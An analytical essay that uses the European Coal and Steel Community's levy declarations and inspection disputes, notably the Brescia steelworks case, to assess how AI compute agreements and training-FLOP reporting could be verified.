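# What the European Coal and Steel Community's monitoring record teaches about verifying AI compute agreements

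## The High Authority and the compute agreements it is compared with

The European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC) was an organization through which Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany ran a common market in coal and steel. Ministers of the six countries signed its founding treaty in Paris on 18 April 1951, and the treaty was in force from 1952 to 2002. The ECSC's executive, the High Authority, gathered production figures from private firms, sent inspectors to check their books, taxed each tonne they produced and fined firms that cheated. Few international bodies have held such powers over private companies.

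Researchers have proposed compute agreements, under which states or companies would limit or set conditions on the use of the specialized chips that train artificial intelligence (AI) models. Anyone enforcing one would have to establish who holds the chips and what the chips are computing, and would at first depend on what the holders report. The High Authority was in much the same position with steelworks, and had only forms, ledgers and invoices to work with.

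### Why six states pooled coal and steel

Every armaments industry of the period depended on coal and steel, and France and Germany had fought three wars since 1870. On 9 May 1950 Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed to put both countries' coal and steel production under one authority that other European states could join. He argued that shared production would make a war between the two materially impossible. The signatories of the *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951) stated the same purpose in its preamble, where they resolved "to substitute for historic rivalries a fusion of their essential interests". West Germany also had its own reason to join, because the Allies still capped its steel output and an international authority still decided how much Ruhr coal was exported. Schuman's plan would replace these one-sided controls with rules that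 bound all six member countries.

The treaty's working articles are mostly about trade. They abolish customs duties, quotas, subsidies and price discrimination in coal and steel, and they forbid firms to divide up markets. The High Authority collected information to run the coal and steel market, so the ECSC differed from an arms-control regime whose inspectors search a rival's territory for hidden weapons. Article 5 also required the institutions to work "with as little administrative machinery as possible", and a small staff has to rely heavily on what firms report about themselves.

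The High Authority had nine members with six-year terms. Governments picked eight of them, and those eight elected the ninth. Members could not take instructions from any government, and they could not hold an interest in a coal or steel business during their term or for three years after it. They decided by majority vote. A decision addressed to a firm became binding as soon as the firm received notice, with no need for a national law. The High Authority could also issue recommendations, which set a goal but left the means open, and opinions, which were not binding.

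Some of the High Authority's decisions needed the assent of the Council, which had one minister from each state. The most far-reaching of these was imposing production quotas under Article 58. A proposal passed if a majority of the states voted for it, including at least one that produced a fifth or more of the Community's coal and steel by value. If the vote was tied and the High Authority maintained its proposal after a second reading, the proposal passed with the support of two states that each produced that much.

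The Assembly had 78 delegates from the national parliaments. It debated the High Authority's annual report and could force all nine members to resign by a two-thirds vote of censure, but it had no part in individual decisions.

A firm could challenge a High Authority decision that concerned it in the Court of Justice, which had seven judges. It had one month to do so, and had to argue that the High Authority had lacked legal competence, broken an essential procedure, violated the treaty or abused its power. The Court could not ordinarily reopen the High Authority's assessment of economic facts. It had wider jurisdiction over fines, and a firm appealing against a fine could also challenge the rule it was accused of breaking. A decision stayed in force during an appeal unless the Court suspended it.

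The High Authority's powers passed to the European Commission on 1 July 1967, when a merger treaty combined the executives of the ECSC, the European Economic Community and Euratom, the atomic energy community. A later consolidated text of the *Treaty Establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* still lists the High Authority among the institutions, with a note that "the Commission" replaces that name from then on. The Commission enforced steel quotas in the 1980s under this 1951 treaty. Article 97 limited the treaty to fifty years, and it expired on 23 July 2002.

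### The powers in Articles 47 and 86

The High Authority did most of its monitoring under two articles of the 1951 treaty. One of them, Article 47, allowed it to gather whatever information its mission required and to have that information checked. The article does not list documents or products. A firm that thought a request went beyond the mission could challenge it before the Court.

The same article set a fine of up to 1 per cent of annual turnover for a firm that evaded its obligations or knowingly supplied false information. If the violation continued, the High Authority could add a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. Article 82 counted only turnover in coal and steel products. For a steelmaker that sold 100 million a year of those products, in whatever currency, the fine could not exceed 1 million, and the daily penalty could reach about 13,700. At that rate,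 73 days of refusal would cost as much as the maximum fine, and a year would cost five times as much. A long refusal could therefore cost a firm much more than a single false return. A firm that saved more than 1 per cent of its turnover by lying could still profit after being caught, unless the High Authority recovered the money another way.

Several provisions protected firms. Article 36 gave a firm the right to present its views before any fine. Article 47 forbade the High Authority to disclose professional secrets, in particular a firm's commercial relations and the breakdown of its costs, and a firm damaged by a leak could sue for compensation. Once imposed, though, fines were simple to collect. Under Article 92, a national minister certified that the decision was authentic, ordinary national enforcement procedures applied, and only the Court could halt enforcement.

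Article 86 gave High Authority officials who were verifying information in a member state the same rights and powers as that state's own tax officials, to the extent that their mission required. The High Authority had to inform the state of the mission and the officials' status, and national officials could assist if either side asked. This arrangement spared the six governments from negotiating a code of inspection, since each already had a tax service that could examine a company's accounts. However, tax law differed between countries, so inspectors' powers also varied, and they could not exceed those of local tax officials.

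Both articles applied only to certain firms. Article 80 defined an "enterprise" as a producer of coal or steel within the six countries, and it included dealers only for the rules on cartels and mergers. The High Authority had a slower procedure for governments under Article 88. It could record that a state had broken its obligations and set a deadline for compliance, and the state could contest the finding in Court. If the state still failed to comply, the High Authority needed the approval of two-thirds of the Council before it could withhold payments or authorize countermeasures by the other states.

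### What a compute agreement would have to verify

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor built for the huge volume of parallel arithmetic that AI models require. A data centre is a building or campus that houses many such chips and supplies them with power, cooling and network connections. Compute is the computing work that trains or runs a model, although some papers, including *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack, Trager and colleagues, also use the word for the chips. A training run is the continuous computation that produces or improves a model.

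Training runs are usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a job, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a machine. Regulators have used both measures (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order required reports on computing clusters that exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second and had fast internal networks. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025.

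An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training. Ten thousand of them, running at 40 per cent of that speed, would reach the European threshold in about 29 days. Such a cluster corresponds to a facility of about 10 megawatts, by the conversion used in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

Verification has two halves. Declared compute means chips that their holder has reported to the verifying body, and undeclared compute means chips that the holder has hidden from it. A verifier must establish that the declared chips do what the agreement allows, and that no significant quantity of chips remains undeclared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the two halves down further:

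- The models and outputs that a developer declares came about in the way the developer claims.
- Those models, and the data and code behind them, have the required properties, such as an acceptable result on an agreed safety test.
- The declared work accounts for everything that known data centres did, so that no secret training run took place in a building the verifier already watches.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could carry out a violation.

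An agreement has to define "significant" with a number, and that number determines how hard the agreement is to verify. Baker and colleagues consider only the use of thousands of AI chips over several months. Koopmanschap and Barten consider what happens as better algorithms make dangerous training runs possible with fewer chips. They expect a strict regime could still control known chips and track new ones from the factory, because very few companies make the essential parts. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. They expect enforcement to fail first at finding chips that are already hidden.

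Their figures for that search come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI used public sources to identify the facilities that house 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large and visible sites, so a determined search would find more. Ownership was easier to trace. Epoch AI matched 15.7 million chips to a company and attributed 1.12 million to China, leaving 3.36 million split between smaller known firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably find facilities above 10 megawatts and may miss smaller ones. The cluster in the arithmetic above, which could pass the European threshold within a month, is at that limit.

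Different authors propose many of the same verification methods. Most of the methods below appear in Baker and colleagues or in the *Summary* of verification mechanisms, a plain-language account from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival.

- Inspectors visit data centres, count the chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras.
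- A registry follows each new chip from the factory to the data centre that receives it.
- A chip exchanges signals with several distant servers, and the delays show roughly where on Earth it is.
- Security features inside the chip record traces of its activity for confidential analysis.
- Network taps, which both sides have vetted, intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared use.
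- Power meters and other sensors estimate how much computing a data centre has done, for comparison with the total it declared.
- The verifier repeats a sample of the declared work on trusted hardware to see whether the results match.
- Software infers from power draw and network traffic whether chips are training a model or doing something else.
- Cloud companies establish who their large customers are and report unusually heavy use.
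- Whistleblower programmes give staff a protected way to report violations.
- Inspectors interview staff and look for inconsistencies between their accounts.
- Intelligence agencies search for hidden sites with satellites, intercepted communications and informants.

These verification mechanisms differ most in how soon anyone could use them. MIRI thinks in-person inspections could begin almost immediately if the parties grant access. Harack and colleagues think that monitoring devices outside the chip might take as little as several months of focused effort. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years for such chips to become widespread enough. Software that recognizes training has reached 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures in cooperative conditions, but nobody has systematically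 tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature.

Ansari observes that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have so far all relied on compute figures that developers supply, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them. An early compute agreement would probably use declarations, audits and visits, as the High Authority did, while engineers finished developing better instruments. Harack and colleagues oppose relying only on personnel-based checks, which can be unreliable and can expose secrets. They see such checks mainly as a parallel system that states could set up quickly.

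Harack and colleagues also mention the ECSC, as an example of states pooling resources in a field close to their security and prosperity. They rate pooling agreements as verifiable today, since members of a shared institution can usually see what happens to the shared resources, but they think regulation of data-centre computation would become verifiable only after five years of serious effort. The ECSC combined pooling with regulation. States pooled authority over an industry, but private companies still owned the furnaces, and the High Authority had to regulate companies that could gain by deceiving it. Its relationship with those companies is the closer match for a compute agreement.

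### Where matters stood in December 2026

By the first week of December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to little more than talking about AI. They held their first AI dialogue in September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Later that month they announced a standing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The dialogue's purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and neither announcement, as quoted, provides for counting chips or examining training runs.

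Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China. Export controls limit compute without requiring the other side's consent or an inspector in a Chinese data centre, but they still raise a verification problem. Ansari notes that they depend on an ability to detect chips diverted through third countries, which the controls themselves do not provide.

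The main instrument inside the United States was the September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It originally had no deadlines, but the companies accepted some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By the end of that month, each company would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each would have minimum internal standards for those controls and would aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

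Even with the new dates, the Accord's pledges remained voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) pointed out on 6 December in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The pledges also have a narrower subject than a compute agreement. The White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* refers to controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The published milestones include nothing on how many chips a company holds or where it keeps them.

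Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wanted to go further. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. He called this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The next steps would be coordination among companies in democratic countries and then, to the extent possible, with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI systems build their own successors, and pacing of the most advanced development generally. Amodei still rejected a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

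An evaluator who works inside the company and can look at its training processes resembles a High Authority inspector more closely than does an auditor whom the company picks and pays. But Anthropic admitted its evaluators voluntarily, whereas Article 86 required a steelworks to admit inspectors, and one that refused incurred the daily penalty.

### How to judge whether a practice carries over

The success of a practice in the steel industry is weak evidence that it would succeed with chips, and the reason it succeeded matters more. Suppose that firms filed accurate production figures every month. They may have done so because they feared inspectors, because the sums at stake were too small to be worth lying about, or because a false figure would have contradicted a customer's invoice. Each explanation has a different consequence for AI. If invoices kept the figures accurate, a compute agreement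 needs similar records held by someone other than the developer, which raises the question of whether a training run produces any.

The ECSC's experience with a practice applies to compute agreements only if the conditions that made the practice work or fail also hold for chips. Some failures came from badly drafted rules, which a new agreement could draft better. Others came from features of the coal and steel industries, and these count against a compute agreement only if AI developers and data centres share those features.

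Fines and court rulings document only the cheating that the High Authority discovered, a bias that this test cannot remove. If a year has few violations on file, the firms may have been honest or the inspections may have been poor. Determining which requires evidence from outside the firms' own returns.

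## The production levy and the monthly declarations

From January 1953, coal and steel firms in the six countries had to tell the High Authority every month how many tonnes they had produced, and pay a tax on each tonne. Firms paid this tax, the levy, directly to the High Authority, not through their governments. De Feo (2015), in *A History of Budgetary Powers and Politics in the EU*, lists its permitted uses: administration, aid for adapting to industrial change, research, and a guarantee fund that backed the High Authority's borrowing. The High Authority needed the Council's agreement to set a rate above 1 per cent.

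The levy returns were routine paperwork from firms that nobody had accused of anything, as is most of what any verifier receives.

### How the High Authority calculated the levy

The High Authority set out its method in *High Authority Decision No 2-52 ECSC (23 December 1952)*. The levy applied to six classes of product: brown coal briquettes and semi-coke, hard coal, pig iron not used for making ingots, ingots of basic Bessemer steel (an older process suited to phosphorus-rich ore), ingots of other steel, and finished products. Steel contains value that comes from coal, and a finished beam contains value that comes from an ingot, so a simple percentage of each product's price would have taxed the same value several times. The treaty told the High Authority to avoid this as far as possible, and it did so in four steps:

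1. It estimated the value of the whole Community's output of a product at factory-gate prices and divided by the tonnage, which gave an average value per tonne.
2. It subtracted the value of the taxed products that went into an average tonne. For steel this meant the coal used directly and the coal used to make the pig iron. For finished products it meant the ingots.
3. It multiplied the remainder by the levy rate and published the result as a sum per tonne.
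4. Each firm multiplied that sum by its own tonnage.

The Commission still used this method two decades later, and its *Decision No 3329/74/ECSC of the Commission* (1974) gives all the numbers for 1975. The average tonne of steel ingots other than basic Bessemer was worth 132.19 units of account, the Community's bookkeeping currency. Making it took 0.333 tonnes of hard coal at 20.47 units a tonne. The rate was 0.29 per cent, so the levy per tonne was:

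(132.19 − 0.333 × 20.47) × 0.0029 ≈ 0.3636 units

The published figure is 0.36357. A works that produced 10,000 tonnes in a month therefore owed about 3,636 units, on steel worth 1.32 million.

The same figures show that the deductions worked. Making a tonne of finished products took 1.30 tonnes of ingots, and making those ingots took about 0.43 tonnes of coal. The levy came to roughly 0.139 units on the finished product, 0.473 on the ingots and 0.026 on the coal. The total of 0.64 units is 0.29 per cent of the finished product's average value of 220.32 units, the same as if the Commission had taxed the product only once, at the end.

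Because the deductions were Community averages, a plant that burned more coal than average got no extra relief. The High Authority admitted in *Situation of the Community* (1953), a report it sent to the Council of Europe's assembly, that it had estimated the deductions arbitrarily for the sake of simplicity. Using rough averages made the levy easier to verify. A tax on profits would have required firms to report prices, wages and depreciation, any of which they could have misstated, whereas the main figure a firm could misstate under the levy was its tonnage.

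Firms needed rules about what to include in the tonnage they declared. They had to count coal after screening and washing, with low-grade products at their true weight, and leave out certain special steels. Disputes over such definitions could reach the Court of Justice. *Société des Fonderies de Pont-à-Mousson v. The High Authority* (1959), Case 14/59, arose from a separate charge on scrap. The issues included the meaning of "steel" and "production" and whether the treaty covered pig iron that a firm used to make a product outside the treaty.

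### The monthly return

*High Authority Decision No 3-52 ECSC (23 December 1952)* required each firm to report its previous month's output of each taxed product to the High Authority's Levy Office by the 20th of each month, using a separate standard form for each of its establishments. By the 25th, the firm had to calculate what it owed and pay it. If it paid late, the debt grew by 1 per cent on the fifth day of the following month and by another 1 per cent for each further month of arrears.

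In January 1953, before the levy began, the High Authority asked 574 mines and 434 iron and steel firms for a trial declaration of their output in the last quarter of 1952, on which they owed nothing. According to its general report, *Activities of the Community* (1953), the trial showed what difficulties firms might have with the form, and in February the High Authority sent them an explanatory circular and a specimen. It then opened accounts at twenty banks. The Levy Office had some mechanical accounting equipment and a staff of four, about one person for every 250 firms.

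Four people could compare each payment with the matching return, since the payment had to equal the declared tonnage multiplied by the published rate. This would catch arithmetic errors and firms that declared output but did not pay, but not a false tonnage, because the firm supplied both figures. The consumption averages could have provided another check. At the average of 1.30 tonnes of ingots per tonne of finished products, a works that declared far more finished steel than its declared ingots could yield had either bought ingots elsewhere or left some out of its return. Neither decision requires this comparison. Confirming the tonnage itself required an inspector with access to the firm's accounts.

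The levy return was one of several regular declarations. From 1956, for example, the High Authority used its Article 47 powers to require steel firms to report their monthly sales of substandard products on a set questionnaire.

### The first year's receipts

The High Authority started the levy at 0.3 per cent and raised it every two months until it reached 0.9 per cent in July 1953. Its January 1953 report predicted from 1952 production and prices that a full year at 0.9 per cent would bring in $52.0 million, including $23.7 million from coal. The predicted total is equivalent to about $1.44 million a month at 0.3 per cent. The levy brought in $1.51 million on January output and $1.35 million on February output. February was three days shorter, and receipts per day differed by less than 1 per cent between the two months.

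The figures in *The ECSC levy (1 January 1953 to 31 January 1954)* (2013), from the Luxembourg research centre CVCE, add up to $43.0 million for that period. German firms paid 47 per cent of it, and firms in France and the Saar paid 30 per cent. Projecting from the 1952 figures gives about $44.8 million if the dates refer to output, or $40.4 million if they refer to payments, which came a month after output. The actual total is within about 6 per cent of both estimates.

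The receipts are mildly reassuring, because they would probably have fallen well short if many firms had failed to file or had sharply cut their declared output once it was taxable. But real output also changed from year to year, which would make a few per cent of hidden steel hard to detect. The receipts also wouldn't reveal a firm that had already understated its output in 1952. The High Authority's account of the levy's first months gives the receipts but no count of late, missing or false returns, so the totals cannot establish how honest individual firms were.

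### Does a tax on output improve reporting?

One argument for copying the levy is that it makes returns auditable and pays for the auditor. The first claim has some merit. A tax requires the authority to define exactly what it counts, and it attaches a payment to every return, so a firm cannot quietly stop reporting without also stopping its payments. A levy also makes it expensive to overstate output, which is useful if firms expect a future quota to depend on their past output.

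However, a payment that a firm calculates from its own return is not independent evidence. An invoice is better evidence because the customer also has a copy. De Feo records that in 1976 and 1977 the European Parliament unsuccessfully asked for the levy to be charged on sales instead of production. This would have linked each taxable tonne to a buyer, but it would have missed steel that a works used itself or kept in stock.

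The levy gave the Community's executive its own income, but it is doubtful that this income paid for much inspection. In the 1975 budget, the levy supplied 88.6 million of the 111.4 million units of account that the Commission planned to spend on current operations, and administration took 18 million. With that income, the Commission did not have to ask governments to pay for inspections of their own industries. But in 1953 the High Authority valued the levy chiefly as proof to lenders that it could repay them, and it ran the Levy Office with four people. If a levy is meant to pay for audits under an AI compute agreement, the agreement would have to reserve part of the income for them.

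Despite these benefits, firms had an incentive to declare less than they produced, and its size depended on the levy rate. A firm that hid a tenth of its output for a year at the peak rate of 0.9 per cent would have saved at most 0.09 per cent of its turnover, while the Article 47 fine could reach 1 per cent. If the High Authority imposed the full fine, under-declaring would have lost money on average once the chance of detection exceeded about one in twelve. CVCE's table *Changes in the ECSC levy rate (1953–2002)* shows that the rate soon fell. At the 0.2 per cent rate in force from July 1962, a one-in-fifty chance of detection would have been enough to make under-declaring unprofitable.

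The levy was probably too small to be any firm's main reason for cheating. A firm that sold steel off the books to escape national taxes would have left it out of the levy return at almost any levy rate, to keep its figures consistent. It is harder to say whether the levy made firms more truthful. Testing this would require comparing taxed tonnages with similar figures that the same firms reported untaxed, and checking both against inspections. The case for a levy on compute therefore rests more on funding and clear definitions than on any demonstrated gain in honesty, and it weakens as the rate rises.

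### Two ways to count a training run

An AI developer's nearest equivalent to a monthly tonnage is the FLOP total of a training run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to calculate it.

The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × utilisation

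Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is typically 20 to 60 per cent, because the chips spend time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish. Peak speed depends on the number format, and a chip runs about twice as fast in an eight-bit format as in a sixteen-bit one, so a return has to state the format as well as the chip.

The model-based method, which Erben and colleagues call parameter-based, ignores the chips:

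FLOP = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable values, and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text on which the developer trains it. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter. Working back through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more, for a total of about six. Some models use only a portion of their parameters for each token, and for these N includes only the active parameters.

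Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and the second formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips, which at 40 per cent utilisation would take about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is within the usual two to four months for a large run.

Suppose a developer with an identical run declared 4 trillion tokens instead of 15.6 trillion to appear below the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The model-based total would fall to 0.97 × 10²⁵. But if the developer reported its chips and training time truthfully, the two calculations would agree only if utilisation had been about 10 per cent, which is half the low end of the normal range. A regulator could reasonably ask why the developer had used expensive chips so inefficiently.

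Such a regulator has to allow for some disagreement between the two methods even when a developer is honest. Across 23 models for which developers had published enough detail, the results differed by a factor of about 1.4, and Erben and colleagues say the factor is usually no more than 2. They treat a factor of more than 10 as evidence of non-compliance. The fourfold lie described above falls between 2 and 10, so the regulator would have grounds to ask questions but not to conclude that the developer had broken the rules.

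Their guidance also recommends taking the harmonic mean of the two estimates as the final figure. This mean is closer to the lower estimate, so a developer near the threshold could avoid the legal presumption by understating one estimate. If a run used 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the developer halved one estimate, the harmonic mean would be exactly 10²⁵, and the presumption applies only above that number. The two estimates would still be within the normal factor of 2 of each other. Using the higher estimate, unless the developer can show why it is too high, would remove the incentive to understate just one.

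A dishonest developer could falsify both sets of inputs so that they matched. Erben and colleagues accept that comparing the calculations cannot detect this fraud, since the developer supplies all the inputs. The Levy Office had the same problem when it compared a steelworks' payment with its return. A third estimate, based on the electricity the chips consumed, would help if the figures came from the power company.

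### What developers had to report in the European Union

Under Article 52 of the AI Act as it stood in 2025, a developer had to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model would cross it. Erben and colleagues recommended a first notice three to four weeks before training, a fuller one after training and another when the model was final. Developers of smaller general-purpose models also had to document their training FLOP, training time and energy use, but had to hand over the documents only on request.

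A steelworks saved the same small sum in levy on every tonne it hid, but under this arrangement a developer gains from understating a run only if the reported figure falls below the threshold. It can then avoid the duties that come with the presumption of systemic risk. Returns for runs just above and just below the threshold therefore deserve the most scrutiny.

Definitions also matter more when there is a threshold, because a bad definition of training compute could exempt a model altogether, while a bad definition of pig iron cost the High Authority a fraction of a unit per tonne. Erben and colleagues would count the computation that directly updates the final model or produces training signals specific to it. They would exclude failed experiments and the generation of reusable synthetic data, although a recital to the Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.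 When a developer merges models that share a common base, they would count the base once, much as the levy deducted coal from the value of steel. When a developer combines ten separately trained models into one larger system, they suggest counting only the largest, though they concede that this could hide computation.

Reports of chip stocks provide a further check. A cluster of ten thousand H100s could pass the threshold more than twelve times in a year, so a truthful count of a developer's chips sets only a loose upper limit on its training. The count becomes useful when someone also accounts for the hours the chips ran.

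Chip counts do have the advantage over FLOP totals that a seller can confirm them. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring chip vendors to disclose large sales, and obtaining usage data from cloud companies, which already collect much of it for billing. These records would serve the same purpose as a customer's invoice for steel. They are less useful when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, and a developer could split a run between several providers so that none saw all of it. European regulators would also need foreign help to obtain many of the records, since about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe.

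## The Brescia steelworks and the limits of inspection

An inspector had to read a firm's books to confirm the tonnage on its levy return. In the autumn of 1958 an Italian company, Acciaieria e Tubificio di Brescia, showed the High Authority's inspectors some of its books and withheld others. The lawsuit that followed, *Acciaieria e Tubificio di Brescia v High Authority* (Case 31/59, 1960), was about whether inspectors need a reason to check a firm, and how much they may see when the firm also does work outside the treaty. Both questions would come up at any data centre that trains models in one hall and does military work in another.

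### The inspection and the refusal

One of the company's two divisions made steel, and the other made machine components and engineering equipment, which fell outside the treaty. They had once been separate companies, and they still ran separate plants and kept separate accounts. The steelworks sold to outside customers, and the machinery division bought its steel plate from outside suppliers. Since the merger, however, the company had published a single balance sheet and profit and loss account.

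Roemer (1960) described the dispute to the Court in *Opinion of mr advocate-general Roemer*. An Advocate General gives the judges a non-binding opinion on how to decide a case. Three experts worked at the company's premises from 11 to 24 October 1958 and on three days in November. They stopped when the management refused their request for documents common to both divisions. In February 1959 a member of the High Authority wrote to the company that Article 86 gave inspectors the powers of national tax officials, and warned that a formal decision would follow if the company did not cooperate.

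The company replied a week later. It said it had shown the inspectors all its steel documents, including every bank statement they had specifically requested, and that the inspectors had found nothing wrong with the sales figure. It objected to showing the profit and loss account because that account also covered machinery. It asked the High Authority to consider why a firm with mixed production might want to keep at least some of its other business private.

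On 15 April 1959 the High Authority ordered the company to open all its books, in particular its invoices, bank records and the accounts behind the profit and loss statement. It said it needed them to establish the value of any unlawful sales and, where appropriate, the firm's turnover. It also argued that a mixed firm's steel accounts could not be separated from its other accounts, so the right to inspect the steel accounts had to cover them all.

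The company sued on 8 June and asked the Court to suspend the order until judgment. It argued that if the Court later found the inspection unlawful, the treaty's duty of secrecy would not cover what the inspectors had learned. The President of the Court refused the suspension on 26 June. The Court of Justice's *Acciaieria e Tubificio di Brescia v High Authority* (1959) explains that a duty that protects lawfully obtained information applies all the more to information obtained unlawfully. The company had also not shown that it would suffer serious damage, so the High Authority could inspect before the Court ruled on whether the inspection was lawful.

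### Does an inspector need a reason?

The company read Article 47 as requiring the High Authority to ask for information first and allowing it to send inspectors only if the firm refused or if particular facts cast doubt on its answer. It cited German cartel law, which commentators interpreted in the same way, and the general principle that an authority should use the least intrusive measure that works.

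The High Authority relied on Article 86, arguing that if its inspectors had the powers of tax officials, they could check a firm at any time, because a tax inspector does not need to suspect anyone. Roemer compared national laws and found this a fair description of tax practice. German officials could examine a taxpayer's books without evidence of irregularity, and French inspectors could arrive unannounced.

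He mostly agreed with the company. He did not find its sequence in the wording of Article 47, but he thought the principle of least intrusion led to much the same result. Article 86 governed only how inspectors could work once a check was permissible. To look into prices, competition or unlawful sales, the High Authority therefore needed a specific reason, such as a refusal or a good ground for thinking that an answer was false. It could not inspect as a precaution. He was inclined to allow routine inspections for the levy, however, because it resembled a tax and a tax office would inspect routinely.

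That exception strengthens the case for a levy on compute. By Roemer's reasoning, an authority that taxes output has grounds for routine audits that it would lack if it had only prohibitions to enforce. Those grounds would be limited, since he thought inspectors should see only the documents relevant to the purpose of the check. But a single figure can serve several purposes. The High Authority needed a firm's turnover to calculate fines, and Roemer accepted that it might also need that figure for the levy.

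Inspection is a burden, and the Brescia experts had spent two weeks on the premises before the argument began, so it is reasonable to ask an authority to try a letter first. But if an authority must suspect a firm before inspecting it, the most capable cheats run the least risk, because they hide their activity well enough to give no grounds for suspicion. A routine visit also involves no accusation, which would matter a good deal between rival states. A verifier that had to allege cheating before each visit would probably make few visits.

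### Books that cover two businesses

Suppose a mixed firm makes 10,000 tonnes of steel in a month and invoices 1,000 of them through its machinery division. The steel books show 9,000 tonnes produced, sold and paid for. If the firm has adjusted its purchases of raw materials to match, an inspector can find no error in the steel books. The other 1,000 tonnes appear only in the machinery division's records or in an account that the two divisions share.

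Roemer agreed that a firm could record steel transactions in the books of its other business, and that some inspections could succeed only if the inspectors saw those books. But he required the inspectors to have good reason to believe that the accounts contained an error or a deliberate irregularity.

His argument was strong on the facts. The company had described its separate accounts in detail. The High Authority had its own inspectors' reports, yet it had not explained which joint records it needed or why. The profit and loss account was also poorly suited to the purpose because it gave only year-end totals, and inspectors could work out the value of steel production from the steelworks' regular sales and stock accounts.

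In general, though, his condition is hard to meet, because the evidence that would justify opening the machinery books is most likely to be in those books. An inspector who is not allowed to open them has to get evidence from someone else, such as a customer, a supplier or an employee. Otherwise, the firm decides which of its records count as steel records.

Roemer also objected to the drafting of the order. It covered documents that the company had already produced, and it did not specify the types of document, the years or the transactions that the inspectors wanted to examine. He thought a firm was entitled to find these details in a formal decision that it could challenge in Court. He advised the judges to annul the order.

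The Court of Justice gave judgment in April 1960. The headnote to *Acciaieria E Tubificio di Brescia v. The High Authority* (1960) mentions a firm's right to ask for a formal decision if it believes that inspectors are exceeding their mission. It also lists, without answering them, the questions of whether checks must follow a request for information and whether the High Authority could order checks on the part of a mixed firm that fell outside the treaty. The headnote therefore does not show how much of the order survived or how far the judges agreed with Roemer.

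### How the inspection rules developed

The ECSC High Authority's *Decision No 14-64 of 8 July 1964* (1964) later required all coal and steel firms to keep a fixed set of records and produce them for price checks. These included orders, invoices, a chronological record of sales, a cash book and the statements of every bank account, for the current year and the five before it. The list makes no exception for accounts that also cover other products. The High Authority particularly wanted to stop firms from avoiding checks by saying they had no records. The list also gave firms advance notice of what inspectors could ask for, which Roemer had found missing from the Brescia order.

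A case at Stahlwerke Röchling-Burbach, a German steelmaker, shows what can happen when a firm decides which inspector may see which file. On 25 August 1976 officials of the German Federal Cartel Office visited the firm, which withheld certain papers, saying that the office had no authority over the products concerned. The Commission's inspectors did have that authority, but when they came on 7 September the files were gone. Management said it had ordered them destroyed and promised a written explanation, but never sent one. The Commission suspected that the papers were somewhere else.

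Almost a year after the first visit, the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 27 July 1977* (1977) ordered the firm to produce the files. Because the German officials had described them, the Commission could say which floor of which building they had been on and name several of the suspected cartel agreements. If nobody had seen the files beforehand, the Commission would have had much less information.

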